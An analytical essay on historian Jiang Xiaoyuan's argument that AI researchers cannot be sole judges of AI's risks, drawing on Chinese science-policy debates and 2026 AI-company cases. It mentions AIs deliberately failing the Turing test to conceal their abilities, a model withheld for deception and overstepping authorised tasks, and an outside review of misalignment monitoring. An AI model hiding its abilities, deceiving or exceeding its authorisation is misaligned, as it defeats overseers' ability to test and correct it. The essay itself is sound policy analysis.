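# Jiang Xiaoyuan's argument that scientists cannot be trusted to regulate AI themselves

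## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and what Jiang says about AI

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he headed the institute for the history of science and scientific culture in the 2010s. In newspaper interviews and public debates in the middle of that decade, he warned that artificial intelligence endangers humanity. As part of this warning, he argued against self-regulation, in which researchers decide for themselves whether their work continues and within what limits. Researchers and engineers form a scientific community with shared standards, funding, careers and standing. Jiang argues that this community has its own interests and so should not be the only judge of whether AI research goes ahead.

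Jiang came to the subject as a historian, and as a party to a long Chinese quarrel over how much authority science should have.

### From astronomy to science fiction

Jiang is a critic of scientific authority who also knows technical science well. Much of Jiang's scholarly work deals with the history of astronomy. Chinese historians had long accused the Jesuit missionaries of the seventeenth century of keeping modern science out of China, because they taught Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth, instead of Copernicus's. In *耶穌會士與哥白尼學說在華的傳播* (on the Jesuits and the spread of Copernican theory in China), Jiang answered that the missionaries had a scientific reason for their choice. Tycho's system was then more accurate than Copernicus's, and it was also better than traditional Chinese astronomy.

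The work that led Jiang towards AI began as a study of science fiction. He told 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet) that he and a colleague, Mu Yunqiu, were studying the genre as historians of science when they noticed how much of it the British journal *Nature* had printed. H. G. Wells published 26 signed pieces there, and since 1999 the journal has run a column of very short original stories. In 2013 Jiang and Mu began publishing a series of papers on *Nature*, and their subject shifted from its fiction to its prestige.

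Chinese institutions paid authors for that prestige. In a February 2017 lecture, *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We can no longer kneel before the impact factor!"), Jiang (2017) recalled that ten years earlier a single paper in *Nature* could earn its author 250,000 to 300,000 yuan at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities. They justified the payments by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Jiang objects that *Nature* is not strictly an academic journal, because it has no editorial board and its own editors decide what to print. He also says that it has no system of anonymous peer review, but this goes further than his evidence. The statement he quotes from Philip Campbell, then the editor, mentions peer reviewers who help the editors decide. Jiang is still right that Chinese institutions were treating the choices of a commercial magazine's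 staff as a neutral measure of scientific merit.

Jiang and Mu also translated an anthology of *Nature*'s stories. About ten of them concern AI, and most of these have absurd endings and an undertone of worry. Jiang attributes the tone to a kind of unwritten rule in the West that science fiction should question research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. If he is right, the stories are weak evidence about AI, because fiction written to this rule can show which dangers are imaginable but not how likely they are.

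### The quarrel over popularising science

The philosopher and historian of science Wu Guosheng, then at Peking University, was one of the main participants in the Chinese dispute and gives the fullest account of it. In *当代中国的科学传播* ("Science Communication in Contemporary China"), Wu (2016) describes an official camp, a critical camp, and a group of media scholars between them who care mostly about technique and do not dispute the official view.

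The official camp practises *kepu*, short for the popularisation of science. Its main institution is the China Association for Science and Technology, a quasi-governmental body of scientists and engineers with branches down to county and sometimes township level. In this kind of popularisation, knowledge passes only from scientists to the public. One aim set out in a founding document of 1950 was to explain nature "correctly" and eliminate superstition, and a 2002 law requires popularisers to oppose pseudoscience.

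Wu finds three ideologies in this tradition: treating science as an affair of state, valuing it for its practical uses, and scientism. Critics use "scientism" to mean the belief that science is always right, can solve every problem and is above outside judgement. Wu stresses that people can hold this belief while knowing little science. He traces it to China's defeats in the nineteenth century, which led the Chinese to see Western science as a source of power, and to the break with tradition around 1919, which left a gap in values that science came to fill. He lists government by engineers and decision-making by scientists among its present-day forms, so the dispute bears directly on whether scientists should regulate themselves.

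The critical camp formed around the Centre for Science Communication, which Peking University founded in 2001. Its members, including Jiang, were historians and philosophers of science. They wanted communication between scientists and the public to go both ways, and in a 2003 article Wu argued from this that the public should take part in making science policy. Wu's colleague Liu Huajie added that popularisation takes the government's standpoint, while science communication should take the citizen's, and that different standpoints come with different interests.

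It is unclear how much of this Jiang would agree with. Wu says only that all the members questioned the three ideologies to varying degrees. The closest statement in Jiang's own words is from a public debate in Shanghai in July 2017, published in 文汇讲堂's *人工智能* (2017), the record of a newspaper's lecture series. Jiang said that people used to think science and technology were infinitely good, but now had to consider that they also bring danger.

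The popularisers responded harshly. Zhang Daoyi, honorary head of the association of popular science writers, asked whether the Chinese government was not the people's government. If it was, a "citizen's standpoint" opposed to the government's made no sense. The head of a research institute at the state news agency Xinhua accused Wu of denying the Party's principles for journalism. These political charges don't settle whether the public should have a say over research.

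A better defence of popularisation starts from the damage that false beliefs do. In *“沉不下去的橡皮鸭”与科普工作者重任* (2013), Sun, an employee of the official association, compares superstition to a rubber duck that will not sink. Wang Lin, a self-styled *qigong* master, had just become a national scandal, the latest in a series of healers and gurus, and Sun concluded that popularisers still had to defend the dignity of science. The worry is reasonable, and anyone who wants the public to judge research has to take into account that gurus can fool it. But Wu notes that quite a few scientists had also believed in *qigong* and paranormal powers since the 1980s, so scientific training was no sure protection either.

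The dispute over scientism was heated partly because people used its terms differently. Xiao (2002), in *概论科学主义与反科学主义*, reported that one side thought scientism was good for a country whose science was still undeveloped, while the other used the word only as a reproach. Li Xia (2004), in *简析科学、科学主义与反科学主义*, complained that the disputants were confusing science with scientism and were perhaps describing the same problem in opposite terms. The distinction matters for reading Jiang because someone can deny that scientists are above outside judgement and still accept everything in their textbooks.

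### The warning of April 2015

Jiang's best-documented early statement on AI is a set of quotations in a feature that the reporter Liu Liyuan wrote for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (Wenhui Daily) of 17 April 2015. The headline was about whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". The journal *Science and Technology Review* reprinted the feature later that year. Liu (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), presented Jiang's worries alongside the doubts of people closer to engineering.

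Jiang first rejects the common reassurance that AI can never surpass human beings because human beings make it and an imitation cannot exceed what it imitates. Jiang replies that no theorem says a creation cannot surpass its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. The example is loose, since parents do not design their children, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. It does not show that AI will surpass human beings. Jiang grants that the machines of 2015 were very far from doing so, and rejects only the claim that AI never could.

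He then argues that because nobody can foresee technical breakthroughs, the decisive one may come soon. His most quoted sentence comes from this argument, where he calls AI and bioengineering "the two most dangerous things humanity is now doing". He thinks the step from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, to strong AI, which matches a human being, may take decades, but that the step from strong AI to superintelligence would be very fast. He thinks people would begin to lose control at the strong AI stage. The forecasts he cites for the step to superintelligence range from two years to thirty, though thirty years would leave a good deal of time to react.

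Jiang explained his fear with a story about a board game. A program on his computer kept learning from expert games on the internet, until he was winning fewer than one game in five. He then found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases did not contain, and his winning rate rose to 70 per cent. A programmer could have fixed this weakness by adding a rule that the program should learn from any opponent who keeps beating it. Jiang asked whether a program could ever produce such a rule by itself. He said it would be frightening if it could, though he admitted that evidence was hard to come by.

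Finally, Jiang warns that people may notice the danger too late. A machine that had begun to act on its own might look no different at first, and by the time the signs were clear, it might be impossible to respond. Jiang imagined rebellious AIs agreeing to avoid alarming anyone by deliberately failing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Taken literally, this idea is untestable, because a failed test could mean either that a machine is harmless or that it is hiding its abilities. But even without a conspiracy, a test is worth little if the machine being tested has a reason to do badly.

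He also thought the internet removed a physical limit on AI. A single robot has only as much computing power as its body can hold, but a networked system could use thousands of machines. It could also order parts and have them assembled without having a body itself. He illustrated this with examples from a film and a television series.

Web searches found no statements by Jiang on AI from 2023 to 2026. The latest statement found is from the 2017 Shanghai debate, so his warning predates the general use of chatbots, and how he would revise it today is unknown.

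### Li Jie's reply

Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance systems at the University of Cincinnati, gives the most direct answer in the feature. Li accepts that AI learns, but says the learning stays inside the program and a system can improve only in the field its makers assign to it. Li argues that every AI has software at its core, and that software "does not think by itself"; a person must have programmed it. Li adds that machines work towards goals and cannot weigh values, and that an AI might beat one person but hardly the combined intelligence of a society.

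Many Chinese AI researchers held similar views at the time. In *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (Zhu, 2017), a news report on opposing views about whether AI will threaten humanity, Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool, and Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University said that machines equal to human beings were still a long way off.

Li's reply is now a poor description of what AI can do. People still write the training code and choose the data, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, and the same model can now translate, program and do mathematics. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told reporters in June 2026 that AI self-improvement was "feasible but not controllable", according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). Huang saw no consciousness in AI in the narrow human sense but did see behaviour resembling it, and he advised against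 playing up the danger.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has made the recent argument closest to Li's. He said at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that current systems mainly repeat human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge of their own, according to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026). Within months, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is discovery by any ordinary standard. Jiang was closer to the truth than Li on the narrow question they disputed, whether a program can go beyond what people have put into it, but this is not evidence that such a program would turn against its makers.

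### Two separate claims

Jiang claims that AI is dangerous and that the people who make it should not be the only judges of how dangerous it is. These two claims are easy to confuse. Everything he says in the 2015 feature supports the first, and Li's reply disputes only the first. But if Li is right, the second claim becomes more pressing. If AI did only what people program it to do, all the danger would lie in the programmers' choices, and it would matter a great deal to whom they answered. Neither Jiang nor Li draws this inference.

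The second claim can hold even if Jiang exaggerates the danger. Calling a risk small requires an estimate, and a low estimate from people who want to continue the work needs checking as much as a high one. Wu argues that people outside the profession should have a real part in deciding which technologies are developed, and his case for this public participation does not rely on danger. He argues that science is the knowledge of an elite, while a democratic society traces all legitimate authority to free individuals, and that this tension calls for public debate about any technology.

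Other writers link the case against self-regulation to the risks of AI. Wang Yanyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, argues in the survey *人工智能风险研究* (2020) that existing governance can hardly contain the growing risks of AI, partly because companies have failed to govern themselves. Here the case against self-regulation is urgent because of the risk, and would be less urgent if the risk proved small.

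The first claim also does not establish the second by itself. Someone could think AI extremely dangerous and conclude that only specialists understand it well enough to be trusted with the decision, much as most people leave reactor safety to nuclear engineers. To get from the danger of AI to a limit on its makers' authority, Jiang also needs some reason to think that their judgement on this question is unreliable.

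## Why researchers' own interests count against them as sole judges

One reason to doubt researchers' judgement is that they gain from continuing their research, and that this affects their view of whether it should continue. This claim is the interest premise. Jiang does not state it outright in the 2015 newspaper feature, in his February 2017 lecture on *Nature*, or in the Shanghai debate of July 2017. The lecture and the debate do contain remarks that point towards it. Put together, with the gaps filled in, they give this argument:

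1. Researchers gain funding, careers, standing and satisfaction when their research continues, and this affects their judgement of whether it should.
2. If the research goes badly wrong, the harm falls on everyone.
3. Expertise shows what can be done, but it does not settle what should be done.
4. Researchers may therefore advise on whether the research goes ahead, but they should not decide alone.

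The list is a reconstruction, and Jiang's own words support some parts of it much better than others.

### What Jiang said and what the argument adds

Jiang says the harm would fall on everyone. In the July debate, as 文汇讲堂 recorded it, he predicted that AI would cause mass unemployment, that this would make society irreversibly unstable, and that AI might eventually destroy humanity. He also saw that some people can gain while others lose. China leads in the use of industrial robots, he said, but local governments should not encourage factories to install them merely to cut costs while society is unprepared for the workers who lose their jobs. In this example, though, the people who gain are factory owners, not researchers.

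The best evidence on satisfaction comes from Jiang's opponent in the discussion, the computer scientist Wei Hui, who told him that engineers would keep pushing driverless cars forward despite the known hazards. Jiang complained that people excuse AI by comparing it to a tiger that is still small and far from eating anyone. He thought it more logical to consider the danger first and then decide whether to raise a tiger. This complaint about timing bears on researchers' interests only if the people who put off the question gain from the delay.

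Jiang comes close to distinguishing "can" from "should" when he describes his book *今天让科学做什么* (roughly, "What to have science do today"). The book divides science and technology into four types. One is controversial work that nobody needs to do, and another is controversial work that has become unavoidable, where he places AI. Jiang did not draw this conclusion in the debate, but no experiment can show which type a project belongs to, because the answer depends on what a society needs and what it is willing to risk.

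Other Chinese scholars state the distinction directly. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (on the "possible" and the "ought" in AI development) that people should not do something just because science makes it possible. Zhu Xiaomin of Peking University made a similar point about genetically modified food in *转基因安全应该谁说了算* ("Who should have the say on GM safety?", 2015). An agriculture ministry official had said that professional authorities should rule on safety, not "Auntie Wang next door". Zhu replied that a public decision about food also reflects how much risk society will accept, and that the public must have a say in that.

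Others conclude that researchers should not decide alone, but do not rely on the premise about interests. Aidinoff and Kaiser, writing about AI and earlier technologies, hold that a field policed only by its own experts will not deserve the public's trust. This reason is separate from bias, since people might reasonably refuse to trust a closed group of experts even if its judgement were excellent.

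### The lecture against the impact factor

Jiang gave his fullest account of how interests work in science in a February 2017 lecture, which was about journals and a data company, not AI researchers. The company, the Institute for Scientific Information, published the impact factor. Jiang stressed that it was a private business despite its name. According to Jiang, its founder, Eugene Garfield, said the name led people, especially in the Third World, to mistake it for a state-run non-profit.

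The impact factor formula lets a journal raise its score by publishing fewer academic articles. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to everything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of "citable items" it published in those two years. Only academic articles count as citable items, but the citation total includes citations to news and commentary. Jiang and Mu counted the academic articles and found that *Nature* had halved its number since 1975. *The Lancet* went from 821 in 2000 to 271 in 2014.

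Journals could also bargain with the company over their scores. When *The Lancet*'s score fell in 1999, the journal complained that the company had counted too many items, and the company corrected the figure. Another medical journal calculated its own impact factor as 11, but the company calculated 3, and the next year's figure was 8. The company refused to disclose how it chose which items to count.

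Jiang inferred from all this that the company and *Nature* were tacitly colluding. His evidence shows only that both gained from the same measure, and two parties with matching interests can behave as if they had an agreement without having one. The interest premise hardly depends on collusion, though, since matching interests are enough to make a measure unreliable.

Jiang's lecture also uses the case of the biologist Han Chunyu to show what scientists stood to gain. In 2016 Han, then an associate professor, published a new gene-editing method in *Nature Biotechnology*. He became vice-chair of the provincial science association and received a national research grant, and Hebei province promised 200 million yuan in research money. Many teams in China and abroad then failed to repeat the experiment, and Han and his co-authors retracted the paper in August 2017. The case is Jiang's clearest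 evidence that funding, careers and standing depend on research. But it concerns the rewards for publishing a striking result, and doesn't by itself show that AI researchers will misjudge whether their whole field should continue.

Two features of the lecture do carry over to AI. First, Jiang thought the mistake was to treat a business's product as a public instrument of science. He did not blame Garfield morally, because a business is entitled to seek profit, and his criticism does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Second, he thought that in a proper journal, anonymous referees review each paper, an editorial board votes, and the chief editor has one vote. The editor is an expert who has a say but cannot decide alone, which is close to the role the reconstructed argument gives to AI researchers.

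*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research, covers some of what the lecture leaves out. It describes how funders cut the field's money in the 1980s and how the US government then steered it towards measurable progress on military and commercial tasks. Researchers showed their progress through benchmarks, which score a program's accuracy on example datasets. These scores don't measure harm to outsiders, so a researcher can do well on them without ever considering that harm.

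What benefits individual scientists can also differ from what benefits science as a whole, even among those who only use AI. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 67.9 million papers in six fields, found in its first version that scientists who adopted AI tools published 67 per cent more papers, received 3.16 times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier, while the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools need not have caused all of the career gains. A narrower range of topics is also much less serious than the harms Jiang fears.

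### The promise of new jobs

Jiang's second example is about AI directly. In the July debate, he said that when the public worries about unemployment, AI experts give the standard answer that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. Yet the same experts say that AI will be able to take over more than 90 per cent of jobs. Jiang asked whether the new jobs were included in the 90 per cent.

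The two statements are compatible if the 90 per cent refers only to today's jobs. To use an example that is not Jiang's, suppose there are 100 jobs and AI takes 90. If AI cannot do the new jobs, 90 new ones are enough to restore full employment. If AI can also do 90 per cent of the new jobs, the economy must create 900 to leave 90 for people. Jiang's question is a good one because the reassurance depends almost entirely on the answer.

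Some forecasts by AI researchers do cover new work. *Prospect* magazine reported a survey of 2,778 researchers, who together gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would beat people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. "Every possible task" includes tasks that nobody yet does for a living. But machines that can do a job better than people may not take it over, since employers also consider cost and customers may prefer a person.

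Jiang also predicts that mass unemployment will inevitably make society irreversibly unstable, but he gives too little support for this. The labour economist Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, agrees that disruption is inevitable, but recommends changes to social welfare and household registration to limit the damage. If these policies work, unemployment need not lead to collapse.

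The jobs argument is at best suggestive evidence for the premise about researchers' interests. Jiang named no expert who had made both claims, and they may have come from different people. If the same people made both, interest would be one explanation, because a large claim about what AI can do attracts money and a reassuring claim about jobs wards off opposition. Careless thinking could also explain it. Jiang pointed out the tension between the claims but did not attribute it to interest.

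### A numerical illustration

Interests can lead even an honest researcher to a bad decision. The numbers in the example below are invented and do not come from Jiang. A project brings society 10 units of benefit, including 1 unit for its researcher. It also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 units, which would be shared equally among 1,000 people, including the researcher.

Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of 10,000, or 100 units. Each person would lose 10 units in a disaster, so the researcher's own expected loss is 1 per cent of 10, or 0.1 units.

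| | Gain | Expected loss | Balance | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 | 10% |
| Society | 10 | 100 | −90 | 0.1% |

A self-interested researcher goes ahead although society should not, even when both accept every number in the table. The researcher would accept any chance of disaster below 10 per cent, a hundred times society's limit, because the researcher receives 1 unit of benefit instead of an equal share of 0.01. With only an equal share, the researcher would have the same limit as everyone else.

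The researcher's forecast was correct here, so better forecasts would not help. But interests can also distort the forecast. A researcher who wants the project to continue might sincerely put the chance of disaster at 0.05 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. Society's expected loss would then seem to be only 5 units against a gain of 10, and even a researcher who cared only about the public good would go ahead. This second problem may be more serious for AI, because nobody knows the true probability, which leaves plenty of room for wishful estimates.

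### Objections to the premise

Having an interest in a claim does not make the claim false. An engineer who earns a fee for declaring a bridge safe may be right, and the way to find out is to inspect the bridge. Similarly, when an AI researcher says that the danger is small, the researcher's interest gives outsiders a reason to check the estimate, but they cannot infer the correct estimate from that interest.

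Money can also distort a debate without changing anyone's opinion, by affecting whose opinions people hear. Shen Zhiyuan (2015), summarising a *New York Times* investigation for *Wenhui Bao*, described how the seed company Monsanto and its allies recruited scientists who favoured genetically modified crops to lobby politicians. Some of these scientists published articles that used text from the companies. One biologist with Monsanto funding protested that nobody had told him what to say or think. He may well have been sincere, because the companies chose people who already agreed with them. A similar distortion could arise in AI without any company planning it, if people who think the research is too dangerous avoid or leave the field.

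The food companies on the other side of that dispute hired scientists too. Critics also have interests, since alarm about AI can bring them readers, posts and invitations. Jiang himself mentioned his new book during the debate. If the chance of disaster in the numerical example were only 0.01 per cent, society's expected loss would be 1 unit against a gain of 10, so the project should go ahead. But a critic who would gain 1 unit of standing by stopping it would still want to, because the critic's own share of the benefit would be less than 0.01. This is a good reason not to let critics decide alone either, but it doesn't show that researchers should.

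The sociologist Robert Merton offered a better defence of the scientific community than the honesty of its members. He argued in 1942 that disinterestedness is a norm of science as an institution, which scientists enforce by checking one another's work. Han Chunyu's case supports this. His method had made him famous, so rival laboratories had good reason to test it, and doubts about it emerged within months. But rivalry works best as a check on particular results. Competing AI laboratories gain from exposing one another's mistakes, but competition gives them little reason to argue for stopping work in the field, because they all benefit from its continuing.

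A catastrophe would also harm researchers themselves. The sociologist Yu Hai, who chaired the July debate, used a similar idea in his reply to an engineer, which *Wenhui Bao* (2017) printed on 19 July. Yu said that giving machines a human-like mind would bear on humanity's own survival, and that he trusted future people not to let the AI they had created destroy them.

The researcher in the example goes ahead despite bearing an equal share of the loss. If each person stood to lose 1,000 units instead of 10, the researcher would refuse any chance of disaster above 0.1 per cent and would abandon the project. Society's limit would also fall, to 0.001 per cent, so the researcher's limit would still be a hundred times higher. Fear for their own lives should therefore stop researchers from taking large and obvious risks of extinction, but it is a poor safeguard against small ones.

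### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Three cases from 2026 test the premise on AI. Jiang does not cite them, and they concern companies, while his lecture was about journals and academic scientists. Company researchers may own shares in their employer, which earns money by releasing models. They also face pressures that a professor may not, because a harmful product can lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. The difference is partly one of degree, since Sheldon Krimsky's *Science in the Private Interest* describes university science as entangled with business too. Still, findings about companies are weak evidence about a professor who has no product to sell.

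The first case is an outside review. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had claimed that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

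Here an interested party was probably right, but its evidence was too weak, which is why checking matters even when a claim is true. The review does not show that self-interest caused the weakness. Misalignment is hard to detect, and a team with nothing to gain might also have written an inadequate report. The withheld examples fit the premise about self-interest better, because leaving them out made Anthropic look safer, though it may have had other reasons.

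OpenAI's conduct in September is evidence against a strong version of the premise, that companies always find their own products safe enough. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

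It was a fairly easy test of restraint, however. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest did not entirely favour release. The company postponed a product by some weeks, under standards it had set itself, then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Its research continued throughout. The interest premise is about whether researchers would stop the research, and OpenAI did not face that choice.

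The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) comes closer to that choice. More than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably stood to gain from faster progress, so the letter shows that an interest in continuing does not determine what researchers say in public. However, the signatories were self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues. They also asked for a way to control the pace, which is a much smaller request than a halt, and a limit that binds every company disadvantages each one less than holding back alone. Even so, they addressed their request to a government, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the industry could manage its own pace.

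## What scientists answered in the 2017 Shanghai debate

Nine years before that letter, Jiang had raised the question of restraint with scientists in person. On 8 July 2017 Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, lectured to more than 300 people in Shanghai on AI in the twenty years since the chess computer Deep Blue. Jiang and Yu Hai then debated Wei and Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist at East China Normal University, in a round table. 文汇讲堂 printed a record of the event under a headline about humanities scholars arguing fiercely with natural scientists.

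Wei's lecture, which *Wenhui Bao* (2017) printed separately, was mostly about how weak AI still was. One example was a school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with ten heads and thirty legs. Wei said that a computer would certainly break down if it were given the puzzle in words instead of equations. Chatbots now solve it easily, so this part of the lecture is out of date. But Wei also listed AI's risks, including loss of control over drones and driverless cars. Both sides therefore accepted that AI had dangers and argued mainly about what researchers should do about them.

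### The race with other countries

Yu said that human society's highest principle is its own survival, and that an AI which wiped out humanity would violate it. Lin replied that this was not certain to happen, because there was a 50 per cent chance that the machines would wipe us out and a 50 per cent chance that we would wipe them out. Lin probably didn't mean the figure as a serious estimate, but Jiang asked why anyone would develop such machines with those odds. He said that some technologies must be prevented from developing at all, rather than controlled once they exist.

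Lin answered that if China stopped developing AI, American and British scientists would continue, and China would become as backward and defenceless as it had been a century earlier, or would perish.

Jiang conceded it was true that "if we don't do it, others will." He compared AI to the atomic bomb. Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act because Nazi Germany was studying the bomb, but late in life he signed a declaration against the use of nuclear weapons. Jiang took this to mean that Einstein had recognised the bomb was evil in itself and had supported it only because he had no choice. Jiang thought AI was now unavoidable in the same way, and that if China develops military AI, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

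After this concession, Jiang can no longer ask China to stop by itself, at least in military AI, and much of the research behind military systems also serves civilian ones. He still holds that a necessary evil is evil, which implies that the work should end when it is no longer necessary. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. It was thought necessary because its builders overestimated the progress of Germany, which never came close to building one, and the weapons remained after Germany's defeat.

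Jiang can concede this and still argue for stopping, because two countries might stop together. The numbers below are invented, not taken from the debate, and show the value of each outcome to China. The rival's position is the same. In the first case, AI gives an advantage to whichever country has it alone, but racing lowers the value of the outcome. In the second, AI also threatens both countries equally, which lowers the value for each by 2 units if either one continues.

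| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| No shared danger: China stops | 3 | 0 |
| No shared danger: China continues | 4 | 1 |
| Shared danger: China stops | 3 | −2 |
| Shared danger: China continues | 2 | −1 |

If there is no shared danger, China does better by continuing no matter what its rival does, as Lin says. But if Jiang is right about the danger, China does better by stopping if its rival stops, because winning the race is no longer worth the risk. It should still continue if its rival continues. Each country therefore has a reason to stop as long as it can be confident that the other will too. The practical problem is checking that the other has stopped, which is hard when the work consists of software and computing.

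Governments have made only a little progress towards such an agreement. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail.

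The race argument also gives scientists no special right to decide. Whether a rival would stop, and what China would lose if the rival continued, are questions of diplomacy and defence, and neuroscientists are not experts in either. Even Einstein wrote to a president, and the president made the decision.

### Blame and benefits

Yu then asked whether scientists should consider consequences when a technology might cross ethical limits, or whether they still put scientific truth above everything. Lin replied with the neutrality argument that science would always be a double-edged sword, but that the harm was "without doubt" the fault of the people who use it and not of the scientists. Lin added that fear of science does nothing for a nation's survival and will not stop society from developing.

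Jiang did not answer the neutrality argument directly, though his remark that the bomb was evil in itself rejects it. Wei's lecture contained a better answer. Jiang had pointed out earlier in the discussion that, according to one of Wei's slides, the law cannot find anyone guilty when a driverless car causes an accident. The neutrality argument depends on there being a user to blame, but users are responsible for less of the harm as machines make more of the decisions, and the passenger in a driverless car may have done nothing except choose a destination.

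Even when a user is clearly to blame for misusing a technology, how to prevent the misuse is a separate question. A poisoner is guilty of murder, but that is no reason to sell poison freely. Likewise, if a researcher can foresee that someone will misuse a technology, the misuse counts against developing it.

A journalist in the audience accepted that science is neutral but asked Lin why the good uses should outweigh the bad. Lin said that humanity had so far survived its weapons of mass destruction, and that earlier extinctions had environmental causes and no species had destroyed itself. Neither point is very reassuring. People can only have this discussion if humanity has survived, so survival so far is weak evidence that the risk was low, and the species that died out earlier had no technology they could have used to destroy themselves.

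Lin also defended research by its benefits. Lin said that by Jiang's reasoning it would be evil for brain scientists to kill animals to study whether humans have consciousness, yet the knowledge they gain can save patients with brain diseases. This is a good reply to the view that research must do no harm at all, but Jiang's position does not require that view. He was worried about a harm that might have no limit, while the harm of an animal experiment is known and limited.

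Lin's two defences are also hard to reconcile. If science deserves no blame for the harm that users do with it, then the credit for saving patients belongs to their doctors. Crediting research for cures that scientists could foresee would avoid this problem, but research should then also take some blame for foreseeable harms. Nobody in the debate made this objection.

A man from the space industry suggested that humans and machines might avoid the conflict by evolving together. Jiang called this a gentler way of eliminating humanity. He said that people know who they are through their memories, so anyone with an implanted memory might no longer know who they are. This is a reason to object to memory implants, but not to every combination of human and machine, since a person with a robotic arm keeps the same memories.

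### The tiger cub

Jiang asked what could be done about the dangers Wei had seen in driverless cars. Wei's reason for pushing the technology forward anyway was that people still understood these harms only superficially. When Jiang asked whether Wei saw a problem with that, Wei said, "There is indeed a problem," and gave an example.

A driverless car has to obey traffic lights, but a camera can confuse them with other red and green objects in the street. One solution is to give every junction an internet address, so the car can find its position by satellite, look up the junction and read the state of the lights online. Wei said this sounded perfect in theory, but a hacker who changed the signal could cause a crash. The designer would try it anyway, because nobody had tried it before.

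Jiang thanked Wei for his vivid answer and compared AI to a tiger cub, whose danger people should consider before they raise it. Wei replied that while a risk is small or still controllable, engineers think more about whether something is challenging or feasible.

Wei's frank account supports Jiang's position more than any argument Jiang made in the debate. Wei, an engineer with no wish to discredit the profession, described colleagues who notice a hazard and go ahead because the idea is new. In this example they act out of curiosity, so changing how they are paid would not remove the motive. But this is one person's description of how designers think, and it leaves out the tests a car maker would run before selling the car.

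For driverless cars, Wei's approach is also reasonable up to a point. Engineers can learn about many hazards only by testing, and if they begin with a few cars on closed roads, they can correct a mistake before it hurts many people. Liang Zheng, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, made a similar point in *Wenhui Bao* in May 2023, noting that carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and kept adding safety features such as airbags long afterwards.

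Liang also described the Collingridge dilemma. Before a technology exists, regulators cannot predict its effects, and by the time they can, acting is often too late or too expensive. Jiang wants to decide early, when little is known about the effects. His comparison of AI to a tiger cub hides this problem, because everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into, while in 2017 nobody knew what AI would become. Wei would wait for better knowledge and risk being too late. Waiting makes sense mainly when people can reverse the harm. Liang was optimistic but admitted that AI was now moving very fast.

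Wei also assumed that a machine with little ability poses little risk. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, disputed this in 2022. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhang said that researchers had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang meant that engineers could not reliably control neural networks. This lack of control need not lead to disaster. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

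### A limit at consciousness

Wei accepted that research should have a limit. Wei called the existing legislation on cloning a good model and said AI might need something similar. Computer scientists had moved from imitating human calculation to imitating reasoning and memory, Wei said, and might have to slow down or stop when they reached the point of imitating consciousness. Wei illustrated this with the films *I, Robot*, in which a company wants to destroy a robot that has become self-aware, and *A.I.*, in which a robot child outlives the parents he loves.

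Jiang replied with his old suspicion that a malicious AI might fail the Turing test on purpose. Lin then said that conscious robots would be a very important research direction and that every country would certainly invest heavily in them.

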